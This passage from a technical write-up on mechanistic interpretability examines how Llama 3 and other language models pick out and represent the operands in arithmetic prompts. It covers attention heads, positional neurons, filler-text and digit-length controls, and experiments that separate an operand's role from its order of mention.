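$c$ is constant only for neurons that read the operands directly from the heads. A neuron in layer 24 also reads the output of earlier MLPs at the final token, and those MLPs may already have combined the operands with each other or with the operator. So the sum shows that an operand label doesn't require a role computation, but it doesn't rule one out in the later layers.

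### The "All for One" subgraph

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how little movement of information between tokens a model needs to do arithmetic. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B on three-operand sums (A + B + C) and used two methods to restrict the information each token can receive.

The first, context-aware mean ablation, delays the exchange of information between tokens. After a chosen number of layers, it replaces the vector at each token with an average over prompts from the same template that have the same token in that position and random numbers in the other operand slots. In "12 + 68 + 5 =", for example, the averaged vector at "68" still represents 68 as the second operand of a sum, but it contains no information about the 12.

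The second method, attention-based peeking, changes the attention mask so that a token can attend only to permitted tokens. The start marker is always permitted, because the model fails without it.

They found that the model lost little accuracy when tokens used no information from other tokens in the first 15 layers (0 to 14), but the loss was no longer small when this was extended to layer 15. From layer 15 on, only the final token needed to attend to other tokens, and only in layers 15 and 16. They call the resulting model the All-for-One subgraph. Of the prompts the full model gets right, the subgraph got 99.5% right on A + B + C, 98.7% on two-operand subtraction and 85.4% on two-operand addition. It also works on some reworded prompts.

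This is compatible with L2H2 bringing the operator to the final token in layer 2, well within the waiting period. All the prompts in an average have the same operator, so the averaged vector at the final token can still contain it.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the same boundary in three-digit addition by switching attention off from a given layer onwards. On prompts that the model normally gets right, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or more when attention worked through layer 16 (counting from zero), but fell to about zero when attention stopped after layer 15.

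Mamidanna and colleagues then removed the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least. With 59 removed, the subgraph still had an accuracy of 95.5% on A + B + C. The remaining heads included L16H21, L15H13 and L15H3, which attend to the first, second and third operand respectively.

A head can attend strongly to a token and copy little from it, so an attention pattern alone doesn't show that a link matters. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested the links directly in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* because they needed reference answers for judging AI agents that explain circuits. They cut the links between the final token and the operands one at a time, using 99 prompts that the full model gets right.

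| Head | Main operand | Mean attention to it | Accuracy without that link |
|---|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | A | 0.979 | 10.1% |
| L15H13 | B | 0.878 | 46.5% |
| L15H3 | C | 0.843 | 87.9% |

Cutting the same head's link to either of the other operands had no effect. This is much stronger evidence for one main head per operand than the attention patterns are.

The third operand also has backup routes. L15H31 places 0.505 of its attention on C and 0.340 on B. Zeroing it reduced accuracy only to 98.0% in the full model, but from 74.7% to 41.4% when L15H3 was already disabled. Single-head patching can easily miss a route like this. If the vectors at B and C differ only in the number they represent, a neuron that received input only from L15H31 would have indices of about 0.69 for C and 0.31 for B. It would respond to both operands in the same pattern, but more strongly to the third.

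The arrangement in Llama3-8B may not be typical. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, an older model of similar size, need seven or eight layers of transfer, and their best subgraphs often recover only about half to three quarters of the full model's correct answers. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used the logit lens to decode the final token's stream in GPT-NeoX-20B after each attention layer. In 64% of prompts, only one of the two operands ever appeared as the top prediction. They suggest that the model represents the other operand implicitly. The logit lens can only detect a number already encoded in a form close to the model's output, so a second head could be delivering the missing operand in other directions.

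### How a head finds its operand

Whether an operand neuron is a role neuron or an order neuron may depend on how its attention head selects a token. The two-operand and three-operand prompts provide a natural experiment because the same heads are important in both, but the numbers appear in different positions.

Mamidanna and colleagues put spaces in their three-operand template, which adds several tokens, including one after the equals sign. Khan and colleagues write theirs without spaces. The table gives the positions for both templates, excluding the start marker.

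| Prompt | Number | Position from the start | Distance from the final token | Main head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B= | A | 1 | 3 | L16H21 |
| A+B= | B | 3 | 1 | L15H13 |
| A+B+C= (no spaces) | A | 1 | 5 | L16H21 |
| A+B+C= (no spaces) | B | 3 | 3 | L15H13 |
| A+B+C= (no spaces) | C | 5 | 1 | L15H3 |
| A + B + C = (spaces) | A | 1 | 8 | L16H21 |
| A + B + C = (spaces) | B | 4 | 5 | L15H13 |
| A + B + C = (spaces) | C | 7 | 2 | L15H3 |

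Neither L16H21 nor L15H13 selects an operand at a fixed distance from the final token. L15H13 also doesn't always select the last operand, although two-operand prompts alone would suggest that it does. If Khan and colleagues' prompts had no spaces, the data exclude any rule based on distance alone, because L15H13 prefers the operand one token back to the operand three tokens back when there are two operands, but prefers the one three tokens back when there are three.

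L15H13 can't be tied to position 3 from the start, because B is at position 4 in the version with spaces. It could still prefer numbers around positions 3 and 4, which are among the early positions where Ruscio and colleagues found that absolute position affects attention most. The data don't rule out any preference for absolute position in L16H21, because A is always at position 1.

**Order of mention.** "Take the first number" and "take the second number" fit every row.

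The rule "take the number after the first operator" fits L15H13, and "take the number before the first operator" fits L16H21. "Take the number after an operator" is too broad for L15H13, because it covers C as well as B. In ordinary notation, the two rules that fit always give the same result as order of mention.

Neither head can rely only on a role such as minuend or subtrahend, because both heads also carry operands in addition, which has no such roles. Either head could still use a more general rule, such as "take the left-hand argument of the first operation", or a mixed rule that uses role in subtraction and order in addition.

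Attention heads in a transformer can select tokens by something other than position. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small model that adds variables after the prompt has assigned them values. One of its heads retrieves the assigned variables and passes their values to the MLP, so it finds its token by content. For a head to find a minuend this way, the number's vector would have to encode its role, which the causal mask prevents for "226" in the standard format. L16H21 could still use the operator through its query, but then its rule would be something like "after a minus sign, take the number further back".

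It is less clear how L15H13 distinguishes B from C. The ablation by Nikankin and colleagues removed what "68" had received from earlier tokens, which affects both the head's key and its value. Since performance held up, the head apparently didn't need information marking "68" as the second number. When there are only two numbers, their distances from the final token could be enough to tell them apart. Distance alone isn't enough in the three-operand prompts, so either the numbers there carry some information about their place, or the query at the final token changes with the template.

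The failed alternatives to context-aware mean ablation support the same conclusion. In one, Mamidanna and colleagues computed each token's vector for the first 15 layers from a prompt that contained only the start marker and that token. The subgraph then answered no problems correctly. The model evidently needs some context for A + B + C, but this method removes context from the operators and the final token as well as from the numbers, so it doesn't show at which tokens the model needs it. Context-aware mean ablation keeps such context because it averages over prompts with the same template, so it can't rule out that the vector at B contains a mark for "second number" or, in a subtraction, "number after a minus sign".

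Layer 13 may matter for an operand's role. L13H21 and L13H22 are in the subtraction circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found but not in their addition circuit. Mamidanna and colleagues separately found that cutting the final token's attention in layer 13 hurts performance on A - B + C and A - B - C. Yet their subgraph, in which layer 13 is part of the waiting period, still does very well on A - B - C. One explanation is that these heads carry information about the operation rather than about particular numbers, but neither study tested this.

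Naganna and colleagues leave open whether attention selects operands in the same way in symbols, code and word problems. A simple check within ordinary notation would help. L15H13 is also among the important heads for A + B - C, where B is the second number but the model must subtract C. The head should attend to C if it selects the subtrahend whenever there is one, and to B if it selects the second number. Mamidanna and colleagues' attention plots for the operand heads are for A + B + C, which has no subtrahend, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

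## Shifting token positions with filler text and digit length

L16H21 might carry the first number because that number comes first in the expression, or because it has been at position 1 in every prompt so far. Moving the expression later in the prompt would distinguish these explanations. However, some neurons respond to token position itself, so they will change whenever the prompt gets longer, regardless of the operands.

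### Neurons that track position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found many such positional neurons in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses absolute position encoding, and its neurons output exactly zero when they are inactive, so each neuron is simply on or off at each token. For texts of $T = 2048$ tokens, they measured how often neuron $n$ is active at position $p$, written $f_n(p)$, and how often it is active overall, $f_n$. The mutual information between activity and position is then

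$$I_n = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_n(p)\log\frac{f_n(p)}{f_n} + \big(1-f_n(p)\big)\log\frac{1-f_n(p)}{1-f_n}\right].$$

$I_n$ is zero for a neuron that is equally likely to be active at every position. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.69 for a neuron that is always active in one half of the text and never in the other. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if $I_n$ was above 0.05 across Wikipedia articles, maths problems and code.

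Some of these neurons depend only on position. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons are each active in regularly spaced ranges of positions. Their patterns have the same shape but different offsets, and all ten are needed to cover the whole text. This kind of pattern is the most common in models below 6.7 billion parameters. The larger models have none of these, only coarser patterns, such as being active only before a certain point. Voita and colleagues also trained a 125-million-parameter model without any position encoding, and it still developed positional neurons, but only with the coarser patterns.

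The 0.05 threshold suits long texts better than arithmetic prompts. A neuron that is active only at the first four positions has $I_n = 0.014$, because four positions are a tiny share of 2,048. It would have to be active at the first 18 to pass. But such a neuron could easily matter in a four-token prompt. Its mutual information would be 0.50 if calculated over the first 20 positions, so a search for positional neurons in arithmetic should use a short window.

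### How Llama 3 can still represent position

Because Llama 3 applies position only within attention, Nikankin and colleagues treat its first MLP as an extension of the embedding that adds numerical facts to each number's vector. For example, neuron 6206 in that MLP is active for numbers near 17 or 170, and neuron 8969 is active for numbers that end in 8.

The first MLP lacks direct access to position, but the attention layer before it can supply that information, even through a head that ignores position. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see. At the equals sign in "226 - 68 =", it gives the start marker 1/5 of its attention. With 20 more tokens before the expression, that share falls to 1/25. The activation of a neuron that reads the start marker through this head can therefore vary with roughly how far into the text the current token is. The causal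 mask alone makes this possible, which may be how the OPT-style model without position encoding developed positional neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues found no attention that moves information between the operands and the operator before the first MLP, so the effect is probably small there. Later layers, including those with the operand neurons, receive the output of many more heads.

Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask at test time to estimate how much it contributes to the leak of absolute position into attention scores. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of variance in these scores explained by absolute position fell from 0.296 to 0.114 at the first five positions. The mask therefore accounts for about 62% of the effect at those positions, and the residual stream for the rest. With the mask in place, the share drops to 0.016 by positions 25 to 49. Adding about 25 tokens of filler before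 an arithmetic expression would therefore move the expression from where absolute position matters most to where position matters very little.

Unlike models such as Llama, encoders have no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. In *Give it Space!*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained small encoders that differed in their position encoding. The one with rotary encoding retained only weak information about document structure in its token vectors. This fits the idea that the mask supplies much of the position signal in models like Llama, although information about which sentence a token belongs to is not the same as information about its position.

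### Moving the expression with filler

The control itself is simple. The researcher keeps the operands fixed, adds words that have nothing to do with the problem, and records the same neuron at the same equals sign. Filler before the expression changes the operands' positions from the start but not their distances from the final token. Filler between the expression and the equals sign does the opposite. With "so then" as two tokens of filler, the positions are:

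| Prompt | 226, from the start | 68, from the start | 226, from the end | 68, from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 226 - 68 = | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| so then 226 - 68 = | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 226 - 68 so then = | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

A shift of two tokens is particularly useful because it puts one number exactly where the other was. In the second prompt, 226 is at position 3, where 68 was. In the third, 68 is three tokens from the end, where 226 was. A neuron tied to position, counted from either the start or the end, should then respond to the other operand, which is a much more distinctive result than if it stopped activating.

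| What the neuron follows | Filler before the expression | Filler after the expression |
|---|---|---|
| Role or order of mention | No change | No change |
| The number at a fixed position from the start | A first-operand neuron loses its operand; a second-operand neuron switches to 226 | No change |
| The number at a fixed distance from the end | No change | A first-operand neuron switches to 68; a second-operand neuron loses its operand |

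The first row shows that this method cannot distinguish role neurons from order neurons. Filler changes neither the roles nor the order of the numbers, so a neuron of either kind could pass both tests.

The predictions also apply to neurons that get their selectivity from a head. If L16H21 attends to position 1, two filler tokens at the front would make it attend to "so", and every neuron that gets the first number through it would lose that number. If it attends to the first number wherever it appears, those neurons should be unaffected. Filler after the expression will probably not affect neurons that depend on L16H21 or L15H13, because both heads kept their operands in the three-operand prompts, where the distances from the end changed. Filler in front is the more informative test for these two heads, since they may still prefer early positions. Two tokens may be too few to reveal a loose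 preference of that kind, so it makes sense to try 25 or more as well.

### Reading the result

We can't simply subtract one set of activations from the other, because a longer prompt may affect a neuron for reasons that have nothing to do with the operands. A better approach is to fit

$$a_{\text{shifted}}(x_1, x_2) \approx \alpha + \beta\, a_{\text{original}}(x_1, x_2)$$

over the full grid of operand pairs. Here $\alpha$ captures a constant shift, as one might expect from a positional neuron or one that is partly positional, and $\beta$ captures a change in strength. If the fit is good and $\beta$ is positive, the neuron has kept its pattern. If the fit is poor, the selectivity indices $S_1$ and $S_2$ show whether it has switched operands.

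Comparing the two filler prompts with each other also helps. Both have the equals sign at position 6, so a neuron that responds to the position of the final token should respond equally to both. Any difference must come from something else, such as where the operands are or what comes just before the equals sign.

When filler makes a neuron inactive, the neuron's input may still depend on its operand. In the earlier toy example, a neuron had the input $u = 4f(a) - 1$ and was active when $u$ was positive. If the filler changes the constant from -1 to -5, the neuron is inactive for every pair of operands, although $u$ still depends on the first number just as strongly. Distinguishing this neuron from one that has lost its operand requires checking the input to the nonlinearity as well as its output.

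Filler can also weaken a neuron by drawing attention away from the operands. On three-operand prompts, Khan and colleagues reported attention figures of 0.979 for L16H21 and 0.878 for L15H13. If each of 20 filler tokens drew as much attention as the average of the other six tokens in such a prompt, counting the start marker, these figures would fall to 0.91 and 0.62. Second-operand neurons would then weaken far more than first-operand neurons, but only because L15H13 was less focused to begin with. A low $\beta$ is therefore poor evidence that a neuron depends on position.

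The filler shouldn't include numbers or operators, and it should be the same for every operand pair so that it can't correlate with the operands. Testing several fillers of equal length would show whether an effect comes from the words or the shift in position. A comparison is fair only on problems that the model still gets right with the filler in place.

### The start of the prompt

Filler at the front should come after the start marker. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to one token near the start, called an attention sink. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start marker to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B, a sink formed there. Putting filler before the marker would therefore move the sink as well as the operands.

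The problem is more serious in models without a start marker. In Qwen-2.5-3B, whichever token comes first in the text becomes the attention sink, and some heads pass on its identity. For one head in layer 5, the identity of the first token explains 91% of the variance in the main direction of the head's output.

Qwen models split numbers into digits, so the first token of "226 - 68 =" is the "2" that begins 226. Attention heads that read the sink could carry this digit to later tokens just because it is at the start of the text. A neuron that reads those heads would look like a first-operand neuron. If one word of filler were placed before the problem, that word would become the sink, and the neuron would no longer seem to respond to the first operand. This explanation doesn't require a special position code because such heads are known to exist, though Ruscio and colleagues studied them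 on ordinary text, not arithmetic.

In OPT, which has absolute position encoding, renumbering the tokens would be a clean control that needs no filler. The model would treat "226" as token 21 instead of token 1. Lequeu and colleagues did something similar in training, where they gave each text a random starting position to separate position from content. Renumbering does nothing in a purely rotary model such as Llama 3, because adding 20 to every position doesn't change the differences between them, so the prompt has to be longer.

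### Digit length

Longer numbers can also shift the tokens after them, but only if the tokenizer splits them into more tokens. According to Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann's *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 represent multi-digit integers as single tokens, while Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split them into digits. PaLM and the early Llama models also used single digits, while OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

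Take "7 + 385 =" and "385 + 7 =". Llama 3 has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, so both prompts have four tokens and identical layouts. Swapping a short number for a long one is then no position control at all. In a digit-by-digit tokenizer, the layouts differ:

| Prompt | Tokenizer | First number, from the start | Second number, from the start | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 385 = | Whole numbers (Llama 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
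| 385 + 7 = | Whole numbers (Llama 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 + 385 = | Single digits (Gemma 2) | 1 | 3 to 5 | 6 |
| 385 + 7 = | Single digits (Gemma 2) | 1 to 3 | 5 | 6 |

If the numbers have $d_1$ and $d_2$ digits, the second number starts at position $d_1 + 2$ and the final token is at $d_1 + d_2 + 2$. Whatever the lengths, the first digit of the first number is at position 1, and the last digit of the second number is immediately before the final token. Varying digit length therefore can't distinguish a neuron that follows the first number's leading digit from one that follows position 1, so this test requires filler text even in Gemma.

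Readers of published work often can't tell which case applies. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from the main language-processing conferences of 2024 and 2025, and only about 10% reported how the models tokenized numbers.

Llama models use several tokens for numbers above 999. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1385 into "138" and "5". Changing "385 + 7 =" to "1385 + 7 =" therefore moves the second number from position 3 to position 4. However, the extra digit also changes what the first token means, because "138" now stands for 1,380 instead of 138. The units digit also moves from the first token in 385 to the second in 1385.

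### What else changes with digit length

Longer numbers are also larger, so a neuron may respond to digit length only because it responds to size. Leading zeros can avoid this problem in a digit-by-digit tokenizer. "7 + 385 =" and "007 + 385 =" have the same operands, but the second number starts at position 3 in one and position 5 in the other. Numbers with leading zeros are rare in ordinary text, so an experiment using them would need to check that the model still answers correctly.

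A number with several tokens also has no single operand position. The causal mask hides later tokens, so the vector at the "3" in "385 + 7 =" is the same whether the number is 3, 38 or 385. The whole number is available only from its last digit onwards. An operand head could collect the three digits from their separate positions or read a summary from the last one, so the researcher has to say which digit's position a claim refers to. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues found separate pathways for the different digit places in Gemma 2 9B as well as in the Llama models, so the digits may well take different routes.

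The models also differ in what they must predict at the final token, the equals sign, and this affects what they compute there. For "385 + 7 =", Llama 3 must produce "392" in one step, while Gemma only has to produce "3". *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on hidden states to recover the digits of three-digit sums while each model was producing its first answer token. In Llama-3, the probes could recover all three digits. In Gemma and Mistral, they recovered the hundreds digit with high accuracy, but their accuracy for the units digit stayed below 0.24 in every layer.

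A neuron like Llama's "..8" neuron might therefore have no counterpart at the equals sign in Gemma. If Gemma computes the units digit later, neurons that respond to the operands' units digits may become active only at a later answer token. Position would then not explain their absence at the equals sign.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann varied input and output tokenization separately in small models that they trained on three-digit addition. Some models took digits as input and output a whole number, and some did the reverse. When a model had to output a whole number, probes at the equals sign could decode all three digits of the result by the last layer. When it output one digit at a time, they could decode only the digit it was about to produce. Input tokenization made little difference. This suggests that a model with digit inputs and whole-number outputs would suit the digit-length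 control better than either Llama or Gemma. Changing the digit length in such a model would move the operands without changing the task at the final token. The model would need training on numbers of different lengths, not only three-digit ones.

### Aligning prompts of unequal length

Recordings at the equals sign need no alignment, since every prompt has one. But comparing attention to the operands, or patches at their positions, requires deciding which tokens correspond across prompts. Counting from the start fails when filler comes before the expression, and counting back from the end, as Naganna and colleagues did, fails when filler comes after it.

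Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, developed a solution for circuits, the sets of components and connections that a model needs for a task. They start from attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. Let $M$ be a measure of the model's output, $z$ a head's output at some token, and $z^*$ the output it would have if one of its inputs came from a different prompt. The effect on $M$ is roughly

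$$(z^* - z) \cdot \nabla_z M,$$

where $\nabla_z M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the head's output. They calculate this separately for the query at the receiving token and for the key and value at each token it can attend to. The result is a score for each link between two particular tokens, such as the value that L15H13 takes from "68" to the equals sign.

Prompts of different lengths can be combined using a *schema*, which divides every prompt into the same named spans in the same order. A span can contain any number of tokens. The score for a link between two spans is the sum of the scores for all token links between them, averaged over the prompts.

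Keeping token positions separate changes which connections rank as most important. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, two methods ranked connections on a task about names in a sentence. One let positive and negative scores at different positions cancel out, and the other didn't. Their lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, while lists made with the same method on different samples differed by 3.9%. Across three tasks, position-aware circuits matched the full model's behaviour with fewer connections than circuits that ignored position, and with several orders of magnitude fewer on a task about years. A language model given information about which tokens affected the output most could also write schemas that worked about as well as those written by people.

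For arithmetic with filler, a natural schema would be *filler, first number, operator, second number, filler, equals sign*. This would match "385" in Gemma's three tokens with "7" in one. A few details need attention:

- Every prompt must contain every span, so even the unshifted prompts need at least one token of filler in each place.
- The score for a span is a sum over its tokens, so a three-digit number has more chances to score highly than a one-digit number. It would be safer to compare numbers of the same length, or to report each digit separately.
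- Averaging over prompts with different amounts of filler would hide the effect of the filler. The researcher should calculate the scores separately for each shift and then compare them.

An unfamiliar token layout can also make a model fail a task completely. The prompts about years had the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model had to complete the second year. GPT-2 small got all of them right, but Llama-3-8B got none. Haklay and colleagues point out that Llama splits a four-digit year into three digits and then one, so it was presumably never trained on a year split into two two-digit tokens. Leading zeros could cause similar problems in arithmetic.

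Schemas don't help with changes in word order, because the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues therefore had to split their sentence prompts into two datasets, according to which of two names came first. If the minuend and subtrahend have separate spans, "226 - 68 =" and "subtract 68 from 226 =" would likewise need separate schemas.

### Models with a fixed layout

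Small models trained only on arithmetic are much easier to analyse than Llama, but this control can't be used on some of them. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 models, most with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both. Each digit is one token, and all the problems for a given model have the same number of digits. Counting from zero, a five-digit model has the first number at positions 0 to 4, the operator at 5, the second number at 6 to 10 and the equals sign at 11.

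If we number the digits of each operand from 0 for units to 4 for ten-thousands, digit $n$ of the first number is always at position $4 - n$, and digit $n$ of the second is always at $10 - n$. A digit's position therefore determines its operand and place, and vice versa. No valid input can distinguish a head that attends to position 1 from one that attends to the thousands digit of the first number.

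Quirke and colleagues name each component by its place, so P18L1H0 is head 0 in layer 1 at token position 18. They then search for the component that handles each step for each digit, such as adding two digits or working out a carry, and require, among other conditions, that it be at a suitable position. They found every step the algorithm requires in all 27 accurate models that could add, including those that could also subtract, and tested some of the steps by patching. This is good evidence about what the models compute, but it can't show whether a component finds a digit by its place value or by its token position.

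These models avoid one confound that affects studies of Llama. Their subtraction problems include negative answers, such as 325 - 329 = -004, so the first number is not always the larger one. But the first number still always occupies the first few positions.

Filler text can't fix this, because the vocabulary contains only digits and mathematical signs. Changing the number of digits would put the operator in a position that always held a digit during training. The model would probably fail, and the failure would show only that it wasn't trained on such prompts. Separating position from digit place would require training a new model on problems with varied layouts, and that model might learn a different way to find its operands. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer to large language models.

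## Reversing the order of the operands in the prompt

Adding filler text or using longer numbers moves the operands to new positions but doesn't change which one comes first. To separate neurons that track an operand's role from neurons that track its order, a researcher has to state the same subtraction with the numbers in reverse order.

### Crossing role with order

Suppose again that a neuron is active on standard-format prompts whenever the first number is between 200 and 250. When 226 activates it, the reason could be that 226 is the minuend or that 226 comes first. Four prompts cover all the combinations:

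| | 226 comes first | 226 comes second |
|---|---|---|
| **226 is the minuend** | 226 - 68 = | subtract 68 from 226 = |
| **226 is the subtrahend** | subtract 226 from 68 = | 68 - 226 = |

A role neuron should be active on both prompts in the top row, and an order neuron on both prompts in the left column. A neuron that responds to 226 anywhere, or to the larger of the two numbers, should be active on all four. Researchers who study sentences use similar designs to distinguish who did something from who is mentioned first.

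### Why swapping the numbers is not enough

Keeping the template and exchanging the numbers, so that "226 - 68 =" becomes "68 - 226 =", would be simpler but would change each number's position and role together. For example, 226 goes from the minuend, mentioned first, to the subtrahend, mentioned second. The neuron's standard heatmap already includes both prompts, on opposite sides of the diagonal, so the exchange adds no information.

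Swapping the operands in "226 + 68 =" changes only their order, because both are addends. The swap can show that a neuron treats the first and second numbers differently in addition, but not how it would respond to numbers with different roles. The hidden states that Chang and colleagues constructed stay the same when the numbers in a sum are swapped, but this holds only for commutative operators. A model could therefore treat its operands as interchangeable in addition but distinguish them in subtraction, so even a perfectly symmetric addition heatmap is weak evidence about subtraction.

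Correct answers in both orders can't replace recordings either. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = -2 and asked for G(F(3)). Shuffling the rules doesn't change the answer. For each model, Tao compared the distance between the average hidden states for different orderings with the variation in hidden states between problems in the same ordering. Models that separated the orderings more clearly were also more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task. After Tao adjusted for model size, the evidence for the third version was inconclusive.

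The study is correlational, concerns the order of rules rather than operands, and averages hidden states over the whole prompt, so it may partly measure superficial effects of position. But it shows that a model can get the same answer from two orderings while representing them quite differently. A model could therefore subtract perfectly in both formats even if one of its neurons changes when the operands are swapped.

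### Role effect, order effect and interaction

Let $a_{m1}$ be the neuron's activation when 226 is the minuend and comes first, $a_{s2}$ its activation when 226 is the subtrahend and comes second, and so on. The standard summary of a two-by-two design is

$$\text{role effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{m1} + a_{m2} - a_{s1} - a_{s2}),$$

$$\text{order effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{m1} + a_{s1} - a_{m2} - a_{s2}),$$

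$$\text{interaction} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{m1} + a_{s2} - a_{m2} - a_{s1}).$$

The role effect is the average change in activation when 226 becomes the minuend instead of the subtrahend. The order effect is the average change when it comes first instead of second. Here are five made-up neurons:

| What the neuron does | 226 - 68 = | subtract 68 from 226 = | subtract 226 from 68 = | 68 - 226 = | Role effect | Order effect | Interaction |
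|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows role | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly follows order | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Selective only in the standard format | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Follows the wording | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Follows the larger number | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the standard format, the first three neurons all have a value of 8 for "226 - 68 =" and 1 for "68 - 226 =". They differ only on the reversed prompts.

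The interaction is easy to misread. Its formula adds the neuron's activations on the two standard-format prompts and subtracts those on the two reversed-format prompts, so it measures the average difference between the formats. It will be large for any neuron that is more active after "226 - 68 =" than after a sentence containing "subtract", even if the neuron does not respond to the operands.

The neuron that is selective only in the standard format has equal role and order effects, but this does not mean that it follows both. It may play no part in the computation when the prompt is in words, or the new wording may have lowered its input below its activation threshold. If a study reported only the role effect, this neuron would count as partial evidence for role.

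Testing one pair of numbers is also not enough, because the response to 226 may depend on the number next to it. A fuller version of the test records a heatmap in each format and plots both with the minuend on the vertical axis and the subtrahend on the horizontal axis. A role neuron's horizontal stripes stay horizontal in the reversed format, while an order neuron's become vertical. In the small grid used earlier, the selectivity indices were 0.86 for the minuend and 0.07 for the subtrahend. For a pure order neuron, these values would swap in the reversed format.

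Leaving out prompts with negative answers makes the two formats much harder to compare. In the remaining prompts, the first number is at least as large as the second in the standard format, and at most as large in the reversed format. The formats therefore share only pairs of equal numbers, so a researcher can't compare them cell by cell to test the order hypothesis, but can still compare averages. For example, "Subtract 226 from 294 =" has a positive answer, and an order neuron tuned to 200-250 should be active on it while a role neuron tuned to the same range should not. However, a neuron tuned to that range that follows the larger number would also be inactive, because the larger number is 294. Separating role from size still requires some prompts with negative answers.

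In the original pair of prompts, a number's position from the start still determines its role. Pairing "subtract 68 from 226 =" with "From 226 subtract 68 =" avoids this. If each word is one token, the numbers are at positions 2 and 4 in both prompts, but their roles are swapped. The prompts also have the same words, length and final token. Position is still tied to order of mention, which the filler text described earlier addresses.

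### The same design in code

Python allows a cleaner version, because a program can assign the numbers in one order and use them in another:

| Program | Role of 226 | 226 comes |
|---|---|---|
| x = 226; y = 68; print(x - y) | minuend | first |
| y = 68; x = 226; print(x - y) | minuend | second |
| x = 226; y = 68; print(y - x) | subtrahend | first |
| y = 68; x = 226; print(y - x) | subtrahend | second |

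The first two programs end in the same tokens, so a difference between them can't come from the expression or the final token. The interaction also has a different meaning here, since it compares programs in which the assignment order matches the order in the expression with programs in which it doesn't.

This test is demanding because the causal mask prevents the tokens "226" and "68" from attending to the later expression. The model can only determine their roles afterward, by matching the names in the expression to their assigned values. A neuron that qualifies as a role neuron here can't be relying on a rule such as "take the first number".

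In these programs, though, the minuend is always the variable to the left of the minus sign, so "role" could mean "left-hand argument". A function that takes the subtrahend first would separate role from position. For example, if f(s, m) = m - s, the minuend in f(y, x) is x, the right-hand argument.

### Neurons shared by symbols, code and word problems

No published experiment has used the full two-by-two design on operand neurons. In the closest large study, Naganna and colleagues tested whether the same neurons are involved in arithmetic when a problem is reworded, comparing symbols, Python code and word problems in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

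In each format, they used attribution patching to find candidate neurons and then activation patching to rank them. They took the top neurons in each layer and checked which were on all three lists. The overlap was greatest at around 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

Replacing the activations of all but roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons in each late layer with averages left the model's performance on addition and subtraction almost intact. Performance on multiplication and division recovered more gradually as more shared neurons were kept. Removing only the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

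Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one format but got wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80-85% in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when they came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

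This is strong evidence that the late layers use many of the same neurons in all three formats, but much weaker evidence about operand roles. The donor run solves the same problem, so many of its late-layer neurons encode the answer. Copying neurons that encode 158 would repair a failed "226 - 68 =" regardless of how the model told 226 and 68 apart.

The labels support this reading. Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons with the rule-matching method that Nikankin and colleagues developed. Adding up their counts for addition gives:

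| Model | Type of label | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Result | 1,813 | 1,823 | 1,759 |
| Llama-3-8B | Single operand | 406 | 334 | 489 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Result | 1,373 | 1,625 | 1,514 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Single operand | 370 | 229 | 337 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Result | 382 | 495 | 333 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Single operand | 257 | 230 | 400 |

These are counts of labels, not neurons, because a neuron can have several labels. In the two larger models, result labels are several times as common as operand labels in every format, but the smallest model has more operand labels than result labels on word problems.

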